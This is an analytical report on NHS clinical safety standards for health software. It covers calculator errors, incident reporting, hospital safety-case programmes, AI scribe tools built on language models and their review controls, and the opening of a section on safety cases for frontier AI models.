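A patient's later health does not show the GP whether the calculator was wrong either. Of 100 people whose risk really is 8%, about eight will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, so when one of them does, the GP has no reason to suspect the calculator. If their true risk were 11%, there would be about 11 such events, but they would be spread over a decade and probably over several practices, so no single doctor could see the difference. An overestimate is at least as hard to spot, because a patient who takes an unnecessary statin and stays well looks like a success.

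A calculator can also produce a normal-looking result from an incomplete record, without an error message. The online version of QRISK2 replaces some missing values with predictions based on the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, as *Cardiometabolic health, prescribed antipsychotics and health-related quality of life* describes. This is useful when a patient has not had a recent cholesterol test. There is no evidence that this substitution caused TPP's error.

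Other kinds of software can have faults that are just as hard to notice. IT Pro's *Errors with third-party NHS IT system led to “significant” patient risk* reports two later faults in SystmOne, one of which left more than 20,000 records out of date. Users could miss this fault because an old record looks much like a current one on screen.

Even when staff notice harm, their reports often don't identify the software's part in it. HSSIB searched 540,646 records from the NHS's national incident system, covering October 2023 to April 2025. Investigators read the 1,837 records that matched their search terms and found 127 that specifically attributed an incident to electronic prescribing, or about one in 4,300 of all the records searched. Many of the 127 had blank fields or descriptions too vague to show what the software had done.

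HSSIB suggests that staff may not realise at the time that the software contributed, may fear blame, or may doubt that a report will change anything. The search would also have missed any report that described a wrong dose without mentioning the software.

The MHRA runs a separate reporting scheme, Yellow Card, and told HSSIB that it had received no reports about electronic prescribing. The scheme accepts reports about software only if the software is classed as a medical device, and many prescribing systems are not. The lack of reports is therefore almost no evidence that these systems are safe.

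Even when someone reports a hazard, the warning can take years to reach other hospitals. In 2019 a hospital pharmacist reported that staff were recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug that appears close to it in alphabetical menus. A national alert followed only in 2025, after life-threatening reactions and at least one reported death.

### Where somebody could have caught the wrong scores

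A team looking for hazards in a calculator that reads coded records should consider that it might misread the codes. But the earliest errors date from 2009, the year of the first NHS standards, so it is unclear what duties applied when TPP built the tool. The MHRA's notice and NHS England's letter do not mention a hazard log or safety case for the calculator, so they give no basis for saying that TPP failed to identify the hazard or breached a standard.

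Testing had the best chance of catching the errors. TPP could have created test patients in SystmOne, let the calculator fill itself in from their records, and compared the scores with those from the online version. The test patients would have needed a wide range of diagnosis codes, and the testers could not have typed in the values by hand, because that bypassed the fault. In 2016, about two months after identifying the errors, TPP made new code mappings and had the calculator validated with help from the MHRA and the NHS's information centre. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* explains that QRISK2's developers updated it every year, which gave TPP earlier opportunities to test the calculator. The public documents do not show what testing TPP did before 2016.

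Monitoring did eventually work, in that TPP identified the errors itself. NHS England dates this to April 2016 but does not explain how TPP found them. However, GP leaders said in *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the tool in May, on the MHRA's instructions. Pulse reported that the MHRA would investigate whether the tool should have stayed in use so long. The MHRA's June notice contains no finding on this.

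QRISK3, its successor, can also take its data automatically from the patient's record. According to guidance from NHS Health Check, ClinRisk has given the companies that license QRISK3 the list of codes they need. This should make omissions less likely, but each company still has to build the list into its own system correctly. Ardens considered building a QRISK3 calculator to work inside SystmOne and a rival record system, and in *QRISK3 calculator* it cites the 2016 errors as a reason for caution.

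## When hospital teams wrote safety cases

Between 2012 and 2016, a group of social scientists watched teams at nine NHS hospital sites try writing safety cases in a programme called Safer Clinical Systems. Oskrochi and colleagues counted safety cases, and HSIB and HSSIB traced errors after patients had come to harm, but none of them watched people write one. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes what the teams produced and what their hospitals did with it.

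The programme is only indirect evidence about the NHS software standards. The teams wrote about care pathways, the routes that groups of patients take through a service, and software was just one part of each pathway. They did not write under DCB0129 or DCB0160, and they wrote for their hospital's own executives and board, not for a regulator.

### Nine sites and thirteen safety cases

A team at Warwick University developed the programme with money from the Health Foundation, a charity that also paid for the evaluation. Eight hospital sites, seven in England and one in Scotland, took part from 2011 to 2014. Five continued until 2016, and one new site joined. Each site set up a team from several professions and chose a problem. One team worked on medicines for people with Parkinson's disease as they moved between their GP and the hospital, and another worked on the handover from daytime to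 out-of-hours staff.

*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) describes the programme's four steps. A team defined its pathway, looked for hazards in it, chose controls, and then introduced and revised them while measuring the results. To find hazards, the teams used failure modes and effects analysis, which TEWV's CSOs can also use for software, and hierarchical task analysis, which divides a job into steps and each step into smaller ones.

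Each team then had to write a safety case. It had to include the hazards and controls, a "safety claim" about how safe the pathway now was, and a "confidence argument" explaining how the team had reduced the risks to ALARP.

The evaluators carried out 143 interviews, 15 of them with executives or board members, and spent more than 850 hours observing the sites. They also analysed 13 of the 14 expected safety cases. One site struggled with the programme and never produced its own.

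### What the teams found out

Most participants came to like the method. They learned things from going through a pathway step by step that they had not learned in years of working in the same hospital. One found it "quite an eye-opener" to learn what colleagues actually did. Participants also valued having the hazards of a whole pathway in one document, since departments that look only at their own work can easily miss a hazard in the handover between them.

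The teams had the power to fix some of the hazards. These usually came from poor planning, bad communication or confusion about who was responsible for a task, and most sites introduced controls for them.

The main text of the safety cases ran from 14 to 40 pages, and one reached 360 pages with its appendices. Eleven gave a count of hazards or possible failures, which ranged from 5 to 99 with a median of 22. Much of that range probably reflects how finely each team divided up the problem, as with PRSB's hazards.

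The teams were much better at describing risk than at arguing for safety. Liberati and colleagues found no safety case that made an unambiguous claim and supported it with a strong argument. No site explicitly discussed whether its risks were as low as reasonably practicable, although the confidence argument was meant to address this. Some teams listed their project activities in place of a safety claim. PRSB's compliance table had a similar weakness.

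Other teams compared the risk of each hazard before and after their changes but made no claim about the pathway as a whole. Such comparisons are hard to add up because a pathway can involve dozens of technologies and procedures, and a change that makes one step safer may put more pressure on the next. Statistical analysis also did not support some of the improvements that teams claimed.

The team whose safety case listed 99 possible failures concluded that reliability was still below an acceptable level and that the pathway needed radical redesign. They had failed to show that the pathway was safe, but they may have given their board the most useful safety case of the 13.

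### Too little training, and no clear edge

Writing the safety cases took a lot of work, and teams still found it difficult in the second phase. They were unsure what to emphasise and what counted as good evidence. They also had trouble deciding where a pathway began and ended. A team studying prescriptions in an admissions unit, for example, would have to decide whether to include the GP's medicines list, the pharmacy and the ward the patient moves to next.

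In the industries that invented these methods, safety engineers with long training design the controls. The hospital teams were clinicians with other work to do, though in the first phase they had expert advisers, in-person training, a manual and telephone support. A new CSO has 9 to 12 hours of training and may then look after dozens of systems. Software is easier to write a safety case for in one respect, because a product has a name, a version number and a supplier who can explain it. But well-supported hospital teams could not write a convincing safety argument in several years, so it is not surprising that many CSOs produce a hazard log with a short summary attached.

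### Hazards that nobody present could fix

Every site found hazards far beyond the team's control, such as staffing levels. Some teams tried local measures, often resorting to training or written procedures. These are weak controls because they depend on busy people remembering them, and each new member of staff has to learn them.

Some teams left such hazards out. At one meeting, an observer noted that staff thought certain changes would be impossible and "didn't even bother to write them down". This is understandable, but a board member reading that team's safety case would not have known that it omitted hazards only the board could address.

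Other teams instead described the uncontrolled hazards, hoping that senior managers would act. One team told its board that "our processes are unsafe". The participant who recounted this called the team brave.

The boards could not always help either, because getting different IT systems to exchange data, or discharging patients on time, required money and cooperation from other organisations. This is a problem for the NHS software standards too, because DCB0160 makes Top Management accept the residual risk partly on the assumption that these managers can pay to reduce it. For some hazards that assumption is false, and a signature then records only that the board knows about the risk.

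### What senior leaders did with the results

Some executives welcomed the safety cases. One said that if part of a system was at risk, "that will always be made a priority", whatever the cost pressures. Others could not see what a safety case added to the hospital's risk register, which already listed risks and what staff were doing about them. This was a fair question, because so many of the safety cases lacked an argument, and a safety case without one is close to being a long risk register for a single service.

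Comparing a predicted harm with one that had already happened was a harder problem. Hospitals mostly learn about risk from incidents, so a hazard a team had found by analysis could look theoretical beside one that had injured somebody last month. One leader compared this to councils that pay for a pedestrian crossing only after someone has died on the road. The leader also pointed out that after an accident, a safety case would show that the hospital "knew about it" and had decided to spend its money elsewhere.

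A precise safety case helps a board make decisions, but it is also evidence against the board if a decision turns out badly, so the board has a reason to prefer a vague one. Some leaders also worried about the press getting hold of the documents.

Leaders also feared that safety cases would distort their priorities. Boards are legally obliged to act on safety risks they learn about. If a hospital had a safety case for its sepsis pathway but none for its maternity unit, the board might feel obliged to spend money on a documented, moderate sepsis risk while a worse risk in maternity went unexamined. Another leader said that writing a safety case for everything would not solve this, because there would be hundreds and nobody would read them.

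This objection is strongest when only a few services have safety cases, as in the programme. The software standards would avoid it if they were followed, because they require a safety case for every product in scope. But most NHS software has none, so the same distortion could arise between a new system with a thorough hazard log and an old one that nobody has analysed.

Liberati and colleagues could not establish whether the programme made patients safer, because the data on outcomes were too poor. They also could not say how hospitals would have behaved if a regulator had been reading the documents. They suspect that leaders felt less pressure to reduce the risks because no regulator was doing so.

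### Exposing risk or proving safety

Years before the evaluation, Sujan and colleagues had argued that healthcare should use safety cases mainly to expose risk, and less to prove to regulators that a service is acceptably safe. *The development of safety cases for healthcare services* (2015), an earlier account of writing them, similarly suggested that their purpose might need to change in a sector with less mature safety management and oversight. It recommended educating regulators as well as practitioners.

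The 13 safety cases fit this view well, since the teams exposed a good deal of risk but proved almost nothing about safety. A document listing 99 possible failures was a success if its purpose was to expose risk.

*Changing the patient safety mindset* (Sujan and Habli, 2024), an editorial responding to the evaluation, argued that safety cases were a valuable addition to the programme and to patient safety work in general. It described the existing NHS requirement for health software as having a narrow technological focus and limited organisational support. Sujan and Habli declared that they had both been part of the Safer Clinical Systems team, so they were defending an approach they had helped to develop. The evaluators were less enthusiastic but also saw promise in the method. Their main reservation was about making it a regulatory requirement before it had been developed and tested further.

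The purpose of a safety case affects how honest its writers can be. A team that needs a favourable conclusion before its system can go live has a reason to play down what it finds. That reason disappears if the team is only describing risk, but then the document gives nobody the power to stop anything, and the executives in the study could read that a pathway was unsafe and keep running it.

The NHS software standards combine the two purposes. Teams are supposed to expose risk in the hazard log and argue in the Clinical Safety Case Report that the risk is acceptable. But largely the same people write both, often close to a launch date. If they rate a hazard honestly in the log, they may make their own report impossible to approve.

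### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009 is the best-known account of a safety case written to reach a favourable conclusion. Fourteen servicemen had died when a Nimrod aircraft caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a very hot pipe beside one of the tanks. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and it should have identified that danger.

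Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the ministry's project team accepted the work as complete. He blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a way to document what they already knew. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

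The CSO Council's advice on old hospital systems relies on a milder version of the same reasoning. The Nimrod's long record did not make the hot pipe safer, and it discouraged people from looking for hazards. People now disagree about whether safety cases also encourage AI developers to confirm what they already believe.

The people responsible for the Nimrod had more advantages than the hospital teams, with professional engineers, a budget, a formal requirement and an outside adviser. The hospital teams also had unresolved hazards, but some told their boards about them. One aircraft and 13 hospital projects are too few to prove anything about motives, but the comparison suggests that expertise and a mandate are not enough. Liberati and colleagues cite the Nimrod Review as a warning that safety cases can fail to control risk even when regulations require them.

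The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, a review of practice in six industries, had warned that safety cases could become a paper exercise, stop reflecting everyday work or be written by the wrong people. In health software, the organisation that buys a system wants proof that the supplier has a safety case, and the supplier wants to make the sale, so both can get what they want without anybody reading the document closely.

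Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, argues that organisations have reduced DCB0129 and DCB0160 to a documentation exercise for procurement. Flashman, who is chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, considers the standards the right instrument. He wants to involve patients in the process, feed incidents involving software into the NHS's national learning system, and give clinical safety officers more time, authority and protection.

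### Templates, copies and old versions

Oskrochi and colleagues describe NHS safety cases that were barely adapted templates, copies from other organisations, or documents that nobody updated after the system changed. They did not measure how common these problems are. Mawson (2026), in *How tick-box compliance risks patients’ lives*, also describes hazard logs in which a supplier supports a safety claim with a one-word description. Mawson is a CSO and former ward nurse who runs a consultancy in this field, so he has seen many such documents but also has an interest in publicising the problem.

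When one hospital copies another's safety case, the description of the software may be entirely correct, but the risk ratings can still be wrong because they depend on controls, such as patient photographs, that the second hospital mostly lacks.

An outdated safety case fails in much the same way as a copied one, except that the hospital is relying on its own earlier assessment. An assessment of a prescribing system's use with adults gives little assurance about its use with children, as Felicity's overdose showed, and the document doesn't change when the children's ward starts using the software.

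Templates are harder to judge. One public example is the *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* from Concentric, which makes software for recording patients' consent to treatment. It has blanks for the hospital's name, and it already states that every hazard is acceptable or tolerable and that no further mitigation is needed for now. It also already concludes that the product is appropriate for clinical use at the hospital and complies with both standards.

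A hospital could add its name to Concentric's template and have a finished safety case within minutes, but some of the danger depends on the hospital. For example, the template includes an operating list whose consent forms are in a mix of locations. Concentric cannot rate that risk for a hospital it has not seen. If half the surgeons there still use paper, a nurse may have to check two places before every operation, and may wrongly assume that a missing form is in the other one.

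The template also has a useful section for the controls that the hospital must put in place itself, and offers a filtered list from Concentric's hazard log to fill it. A CSO who starts with this list and then runs a proper workshop will probably do a better job than one who starts without it. There is no evidence that hospitals misuse the template, but it would be safer if the supplier left the ratings and the conclusion blank.

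### How to grade a safety case

Oskrochi and colleagues point out that the NHS standards neither define a good safety case nor include a mechanism for auditing quality. An organisation can therefore meet the documentation requirement with a very poor safety case, and an inspector would have no agreed basis for objecting.

Two of the hospital programme's evaluators drew on guidance from other sectors, including the Ministry of Defence's requirements and Haddon-Cave's 2017 paper. They checked whether each safety case was complete and readable, matched the site's aims, had suitable evidence and analysis for its claims, and contained a safety claim and a confidence argument. PRSB's report would do fairly well on readability and its description of hazards, but badly on evidence.

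Two of the researchers from the 2025 audit, Oskrochi and Grimes, have since published *What good looks like in clinical safety* (*BMJ Innovations*, 2026), a tool for assessing the quality of software safety cases written under DCB0129 and DCB0160. With a shared tool, a national audit could grade safety cases as well as count them, and a hospital would have a firmer basis for sending a weak one back to its supplier. For that to work, different assessors would have to give the same safety case similar grades. Safety cases with low grades should also have missed more hazards than those with high grades, because otherwise the tool would mainly be measuring good writing.

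Suppliers will also learn what to write from any published criteria. A consultant who knows that assessors look for a confidence argument can supply a paragraph with that heading, so assessors would need to check some of the evidence behind the text.

A safety case could earn a good grade and still leave out much of what matters on the ward. An assessor might reasonably have given high marks to the maker's safety case for the software involved in Felicity's overdose, but only a test on the hospital's own system could have shown that the adult entry was still on the screen.

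## Language models in the clinic: AI note-taking tools under the NHS standards

The NHS standards already cover AI note-taking tools, a widely used kind of product built on general-purpose language models. These tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's notes. The NHS calls them ambient voice technology, and doctors often call them AI scribes. A hospital or general practice that uses one needs its own safety case under DCB0160 and should obtain the maker's safety case under DCB0129, just as it would for a prescribing system.

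### From conversation to draft note

The clinician starts a recording on a computer or phone. A speech recognition model transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note, often following a template. Some newer models go from audio to note in one step, according to *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an evaluation led by GOSH DRIVE, the digital research unit at Great Ormond Street Hospital. The clinician then checks the draft and saves it to the patient's record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists other possible outputs, including referral letters, clinical codes and suggested follow-up tasks.

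Each step can introduce an error. The speech model may transcribe a drug name incorrectly, especially if the patient talks quickly or has a strong regional accent or a speech disorder. The language model may misinterpret the context, for instance by recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. It may also leave out something important or add something nobody said (an error AI researchers call hallucination).

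Some tools assemble the summary from passages in the transcript, while others write new sentences that combine several parts of the conversation. These new sentences are harder to check because a reader can't always match each one to a single remark.

The company that sells an AI note-taking tool often did not make the language model it uses. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) describes powerful general-purpose models as increasingly common in these products. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, a note by the law firm Bristows, adds that they are commonly the same models used in ChatGPT and Claude.

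The main attraction of AI note-taking tools is that they save clinicians time. The Great Ormond Street evaluation covered more than 17,000 patient encounters in hospitals, general practice, mental health services and ambulance teams. According to the summary in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026), clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. These figures don't measure how often the notes were wrong.

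### The 2025 guidance and the warning letter

NHS England first issued guidance on AI note-taking tools in April 2025. It asked organisations to assign a Clinical Safety Officer, identify the main risks, and complete the DCB0160 documents and a data protection assessment, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). Separately, a tool that produced summaries for a medical purpose counted as a medical device, and its maker had to get the appropriate certification, as Sinclair McAusland explains in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*.

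Six weeks later, on 9 June, the national chief clinical information officer told NHS organisations in a letter that several non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reports that the officer also told them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers of such products.

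Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), written by a committee that represents local GPs, sets out what the letter required. Suppliers had to name a Clinical Safety Officer, pass security checks, connect to NHS record systems and provide evidence of benefit in the kind of service they wanted to sell to. A tool that summarised medical information had to be registered as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. One that suggested diagnoses or management plans had to be at least Class IIa, which requires certification by an outside body.

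Practices had to complete their own DCB0160 assessment before using a tool, and to stop using any tool that did not comply. The letter placed liability for non-compliant products on the deploying organisation or the individual user. It also made the supplier responsible for accuracy, though users were still expected to check it.

Grimes and Oskrochi argue in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that the letter exposed how many clinicians did not know their obligations. They also describe makers who treat safety documents as an afterthought and hospitals that receive very little documentation. The letter itself supports the point about clinicians.

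### Who checks the suppliers

In January 2026 NHS England opened a national registry of suppliers, which listed 19 suppliers according to Pharmacy Business. Suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that they have completed the submission, and it doesn't endorse any of them. Hospitals can find the supporting evidence in one place, but their staff still have to read it.

General practices get a stronger check if the tool connects directly to their record system. Before allowing the connection, NHS England and the company that runs the record system review the product's documents, including its DCB0129 safety case and hazard log. This is one of the few points in the NHS scheme where an outsider routinely looks at a maker's safety case. However, Essex LMC reports that delays in these approvals have left practices with uneven access to tools that appear to meet the standards.

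Companies that certify their own products can overstate their compliance. The software company T-Pro claimed in a published letter that its tool met or exceeded all the core and enhanced requirements of the June 2025 notice. In the same letter, it described the tool as still "undergoing" Class I registration, which was one of the enhanced requirements. The product may be safe, but a buyer who read only the first claim would have thought the registration was complete.

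### Outside the medical device rules

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA announced that many of these tools are not medical devices after all. The device regulations cover tools that recommend diagnoses or order tests, but not those that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the clarity.

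The Royal College of Physicians was less pleased. Its *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a summary is more than a record, because the model selects which parts of the conversation are important enough to include. The College also warns that similar products may face different rules depending on how their makers market them. Two of the MHRA's own examples support this warning. They describe tools with identical functions, but only the second is a medical device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

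For tools that only summarise, the decision leaves the two NHS standards as the main safety rules specific to health software, because they apply to digital products whether or not those products are medical devices. Makers' legal duty to report serious incidents to the MHRA covers only devices. Hospitals can still record incidents in the NHS's national system, but that system has been poor at identifying the part software played in prescribing errors.

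HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation of AI note-taking tools, with a report due in summer 2027. HSSIB's preliminary review found that adoption was accelerating before anyone fully understood the safety implications, and that national work had focused more on efficiency than on risk. HSSIB also doubted that the channels for reporting AI incidents were mature enough to detect new dangers.

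### A missing allergy

Suppose a patient sees a GP about a cough and mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell. The tool drafts a good account of the cough but leaves out the allergy. The GP approves the note. A month later, another doctor, who knows her history only from the record, prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

The opposite error is also possible. The patient says that her sister is allergic to penicillin, and the draft records the allergy as the patient's own. She may then receive second-choice antibiotics for years, because doctors will be reluctant to delete a recorded allergy.

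A hazard log should list omitted allergies separately from invented ones. An omitted allergy can kill, so its severity on PRSB's scale is Major, while the typical harm from an invented one is milder. An invented allergy is also easier to spot, because it is on the screen, where the GP can see that it is wrong. To notice an omitted one, the GP has to remember something that the draft does not mention.

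Some existing controls reduce the risk. If the practice has already recorded the allergy, the prescribing software should give a warning whatever the new note contains. A careful doctor or pharmacist will also ask about allergies before supplying an antibiotic. The patient most at risk is therefore one who first mentions an allergy while the tool is in use. Even an accurate note may not protect her if the allergy appears only in free text that the prescribing software cannot read.

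The main new control is the clinician's review. NHS England tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. Under the standards, the maker has to show both that a control exists and that it works. An "approve" button and a line in the training manual would show that the review exists, but the maker also needs an estimate of how many errors clinicians catch to show that it works.

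The share of errors that GPs catch makes a large difference to the risk. If a tool gets an allergy wrong in one note out of 500, a group of practices that holds 1,000 consultations a week will see two such errors a week. If the GPs catch 95% of them, one wrong note enters the records every ten weeks, compared with one every week if they catch half. Most of these notes would do no harm, but the risk is ten times as high in the second case, and the description of the control in the hazard log could be the same in both.

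### How far to trust the review

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found tools making these errors. If such errors are in the records, clinicians either missed them or did not look. The findings show that clinicians' review is imperfect, but without an error rate they do not show how imperfect it is. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease et al., 2026), a survey of British GPs, found that users reported clear gains in efficiency but worried about accuracy, especially in complex and multilingual consultations.

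A doctor, a pharmacist and several nurses missed Felicity's tenfold overdose, even though the wrong figure was visible. A reviewer has less to notice when a fluent note is missing one sentence.

In July 2026, NHS England and the MHRA sent hospital leaders a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that makes users responsible for reviewing and validating the tools' output. It lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, among the risks that boards should consider, but doesn't estimate how often this bias causes reviewers to miss errors. The MHRA also relies on clinician review, which is present in all five of its examples of tools that are not medical devices.

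Careful checking also takes up some of the time the tool is bought to save. NHS England expects it to save two to three minutes per consultation, and an extra minute spent checking each draft would use up a third to a half of that. Doctors have a reason to skim if their clinic has already filled the saved time with more appointments. Hassey and Gooch raise a related worry, that doctors do some of their clinical thinking while they write the note. If so, a doctor who reviews a machine's draft may have thought less about the patient than one who wrote the note themselves.

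Later audits can't easily make up for a poor review. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), organisations will usually delete the audio and transcript once the clinician has verified the summary. This protects patients' privacy, but afterwards nobody can compare a note with what the patient said, so the GP's note on the cough will seem clear and complete to an auditor.

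A better test would be to put deliberate errors into draft notes from simulated consultations and count how many of them clinicians correct. It would not need patient data, and the tool's maker could run it before release. A hospital could repeat it with its own staff at the end of a long clinic, when they are most likely to miss errors.

Makers could also rely less on review. The MHRA ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction and tells makers to change the design first. A tool could prevent a note from being completed until the clinician has confirmed the patient's allergies, or compare the draft with the allergy list in the record. Under the MHRA's examples, a tool can prompt for missing data without becoming a medical device, so regulation need not discourage this. The prompt could create its own hazard if it appeared in every consultation and doctors learned to click through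 it.

In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper, a GP and the Clinical Safety Officer at the scribe company Heidi, says the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* likewise object that doctors have to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. Training is worthwhile, but the Safer Clinical Systems teams used it mostly for hazards they could not fix, and it would also move the work of controlling the hazard from the maker to its customers.

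### The model underneath

A company that sells an AI note-taking tool has to include the language model it licenses in its own risk assessment, like any other third-party product. With most bought-in software, such as a drug database, the company can ask for a list of the changes in each version. A model developer could supply release notes too, but it would be unlikely to mention in them that the new version omits allergies slightly more often, because it has probably never measured this.

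In this chain, the general practice knows its patients, including how many use an interpreter. The scribe company knows its templates and the instructions it gives the model. The AI developer knows how it trained the model and when it plans to change it, but may know nothing about the practice. NHS England warns that the "black-box nature" of third-party AI makes privacy assessments difficult, and that organisations have little control over models hosted elsewhere. These obstacles also apply to assessing clinical risk.

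Essex LMC says reviewers may ask for hazard logs and safety cases from a supplier's subcontractors before a tool can connect to GP records. A subcontractor that makes health software could provide these, but a developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to have a hazard log for clinical notes. A reviewer also couldn't use a safety case about cyberattacks to judge whether the tool records allergies correctly.

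The scribe company can still learn a good deal by testing its finished product, even without knowing how the developer trained the model. It could play recordings of consultations with known allergies and count how often the notes omit them. Each recording would need to be played several times, because a language model may produce different notes from the same conversation.

Some evidence supports testing the whole product. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, including no reference material, a clinician's explanation, and passages retrieved from a medical website. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in dangerous errors, and the model family accounted for 8%. Adding one distracting sentence to the clinician's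 explanation raised the average rate of dangerous errors from 2.6% to 3.5%.

The comparison used quiz questions rather than consultations, and it exaggerates the effect of the condition because the clinicians wrote their explanations knowing the right answers, an advantage no real product would have. But the result suggests that a good score for the underlying model is weak evidence that a product built on it is safe.

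Testing has to start again when the model changes. In the Great Ormond Street evaluation, the scribe company, Tortus, switched off updates at every site so that the product stayed the same throughout. This was good experimental practice, but the results apply only to that version. A hospital that buys the tool a year later may get a different version. If the scribe company rents a model that runs on its developer's computers, it can keep the product the same only while the developer keeps the old version available.

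In their July 2026 letter, NHS England and the MHRA told hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including "at AI model update milestones". This is sensible, but the scribe company can promise a hospital advance notice of a model change only if the model's developer has promised the company the same. A small company that buys access to a model on standard terms may have little chance of negotiating such a promise.

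Most public evidence of how makers deal with the underlying model comes from their own declarations. Suppliers on the national registry must describe how they monitor performance. NHS England also tells hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently, which is a lot to ask of an organisation with one overstretched Clinical Safety Officer.

### The national review

NHS England is revising both standards, partly because of AI. After holding 11 focus groups in 2025, it ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. In the supporting document, it names machine learning and ambient voice tools among technologies with new kinds of risk that the current standards "do not adequately address".

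Only one of the consultation's 41 questions is specifically about AI. It asks whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology, and it is in the optional third part of the form, along with the questions about third-party systems and risks that pass between systems. NHS England told respondents that changes to the specifications, which contain the requirements, would probably come from answers to the second part. Respondents could propose new AI requirements in an open question in that part, but the most likely result is more advice on how to apply much the same rules.

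Guidance might be enough for some of the problems. The rule on third-party products already covers a licensed language model, and the rule on checking controls covers the clinician's review. Safety officers lack an agreed account of what evidence would satisfy those rules, and guidance could supply one. But guidance could not make an AI developer tell a scribe company about an update.

NHS England has promised a report on the responses but, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have published it. Practical help has also been slow. In its guidance on ambient voice tools, NHS England promised template hazard logs and safety cases for early 2026, but a later page on its website schedules further guidance for 2026 and 2027.

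Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, argues that the standards assume software that always gives the same output for the same input, and suggests adding evidence about how an AI system reaches its results. Gigiu's framework has five checkpoints, from identifying hazards to monitoring after release, and the new evidence goes into the existing hazard log and safety case. For a system that warns of sepsis, for example, the maker might use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input, such as temperature or heart rate, contributed to a warning. If the system turned out to rely on something clinically irrelevant, the team could log that as a hazard before release.

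Using the existing documents is practical, given how few organisations complete even those. But the proposal is conceptual and its worked example is a simulated sepsis system, so nobody yet knows whether the extra evidence would help a safety officer find more hazards. The proposal also suits a sepsis score better than a drafted note. For language models, Gigiu suggests methods such as summarising the model's written reasoning or showing which words it gave weight to. The summary may not reflect how the model produced the note, and showing the word weights requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents the model may not have.

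## Safety cases written for frontier models

AI developers' safety cases for the models underlying products such as AI scribes cover catastrophic risks rather than clinical errors such as an allergy missing from a patient's notes. Some of the most detailed published examples now come from Anthropic, which calls them risk reports.

### The proposals of 2024

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) defined a catastrophe as an event that causes thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They divided the possible arguments for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the safeguards around it would prevent one, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. The fourth kind is for systems so advanced that people have to defer to AI advisers, and it relies on the judgement of advisers they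 have reason to trust.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case should contain and who should read it. The case needs a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The developer writes it before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and the board or a regulator then decides. Readers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

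Most large developers also have a safety framework, a company-wide policy on which dangers to test for and how to respond. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case requires the developer both to follow the framework and to explain why a model that passes the framework's tests is safe enough to release.

One illustrative sketch of a safety case set the objective that the system's yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths should be below one in ten million. Nobody could confirm that figure by observing the system, because after T years without such an event, a developer could be 95% confident only that the yearly rate was below about 3/T. Reaching the objective's threshold would take about 30 million uneventful years, so nearly all the support for the figure would have to come from the safety case's argument.

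### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the first kind of argument to cyberattacks. Three of its seven authors were at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and four were at the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The template has places for test results but includes none from a real model. Its main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

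| Step | Claim | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Neither familiar nor new kinds of cyberattack pose an unacceptable risk | A separate branch for each | A new attack does its damage before the developer can react |
| Risk models | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure | Threat research and expert advice | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
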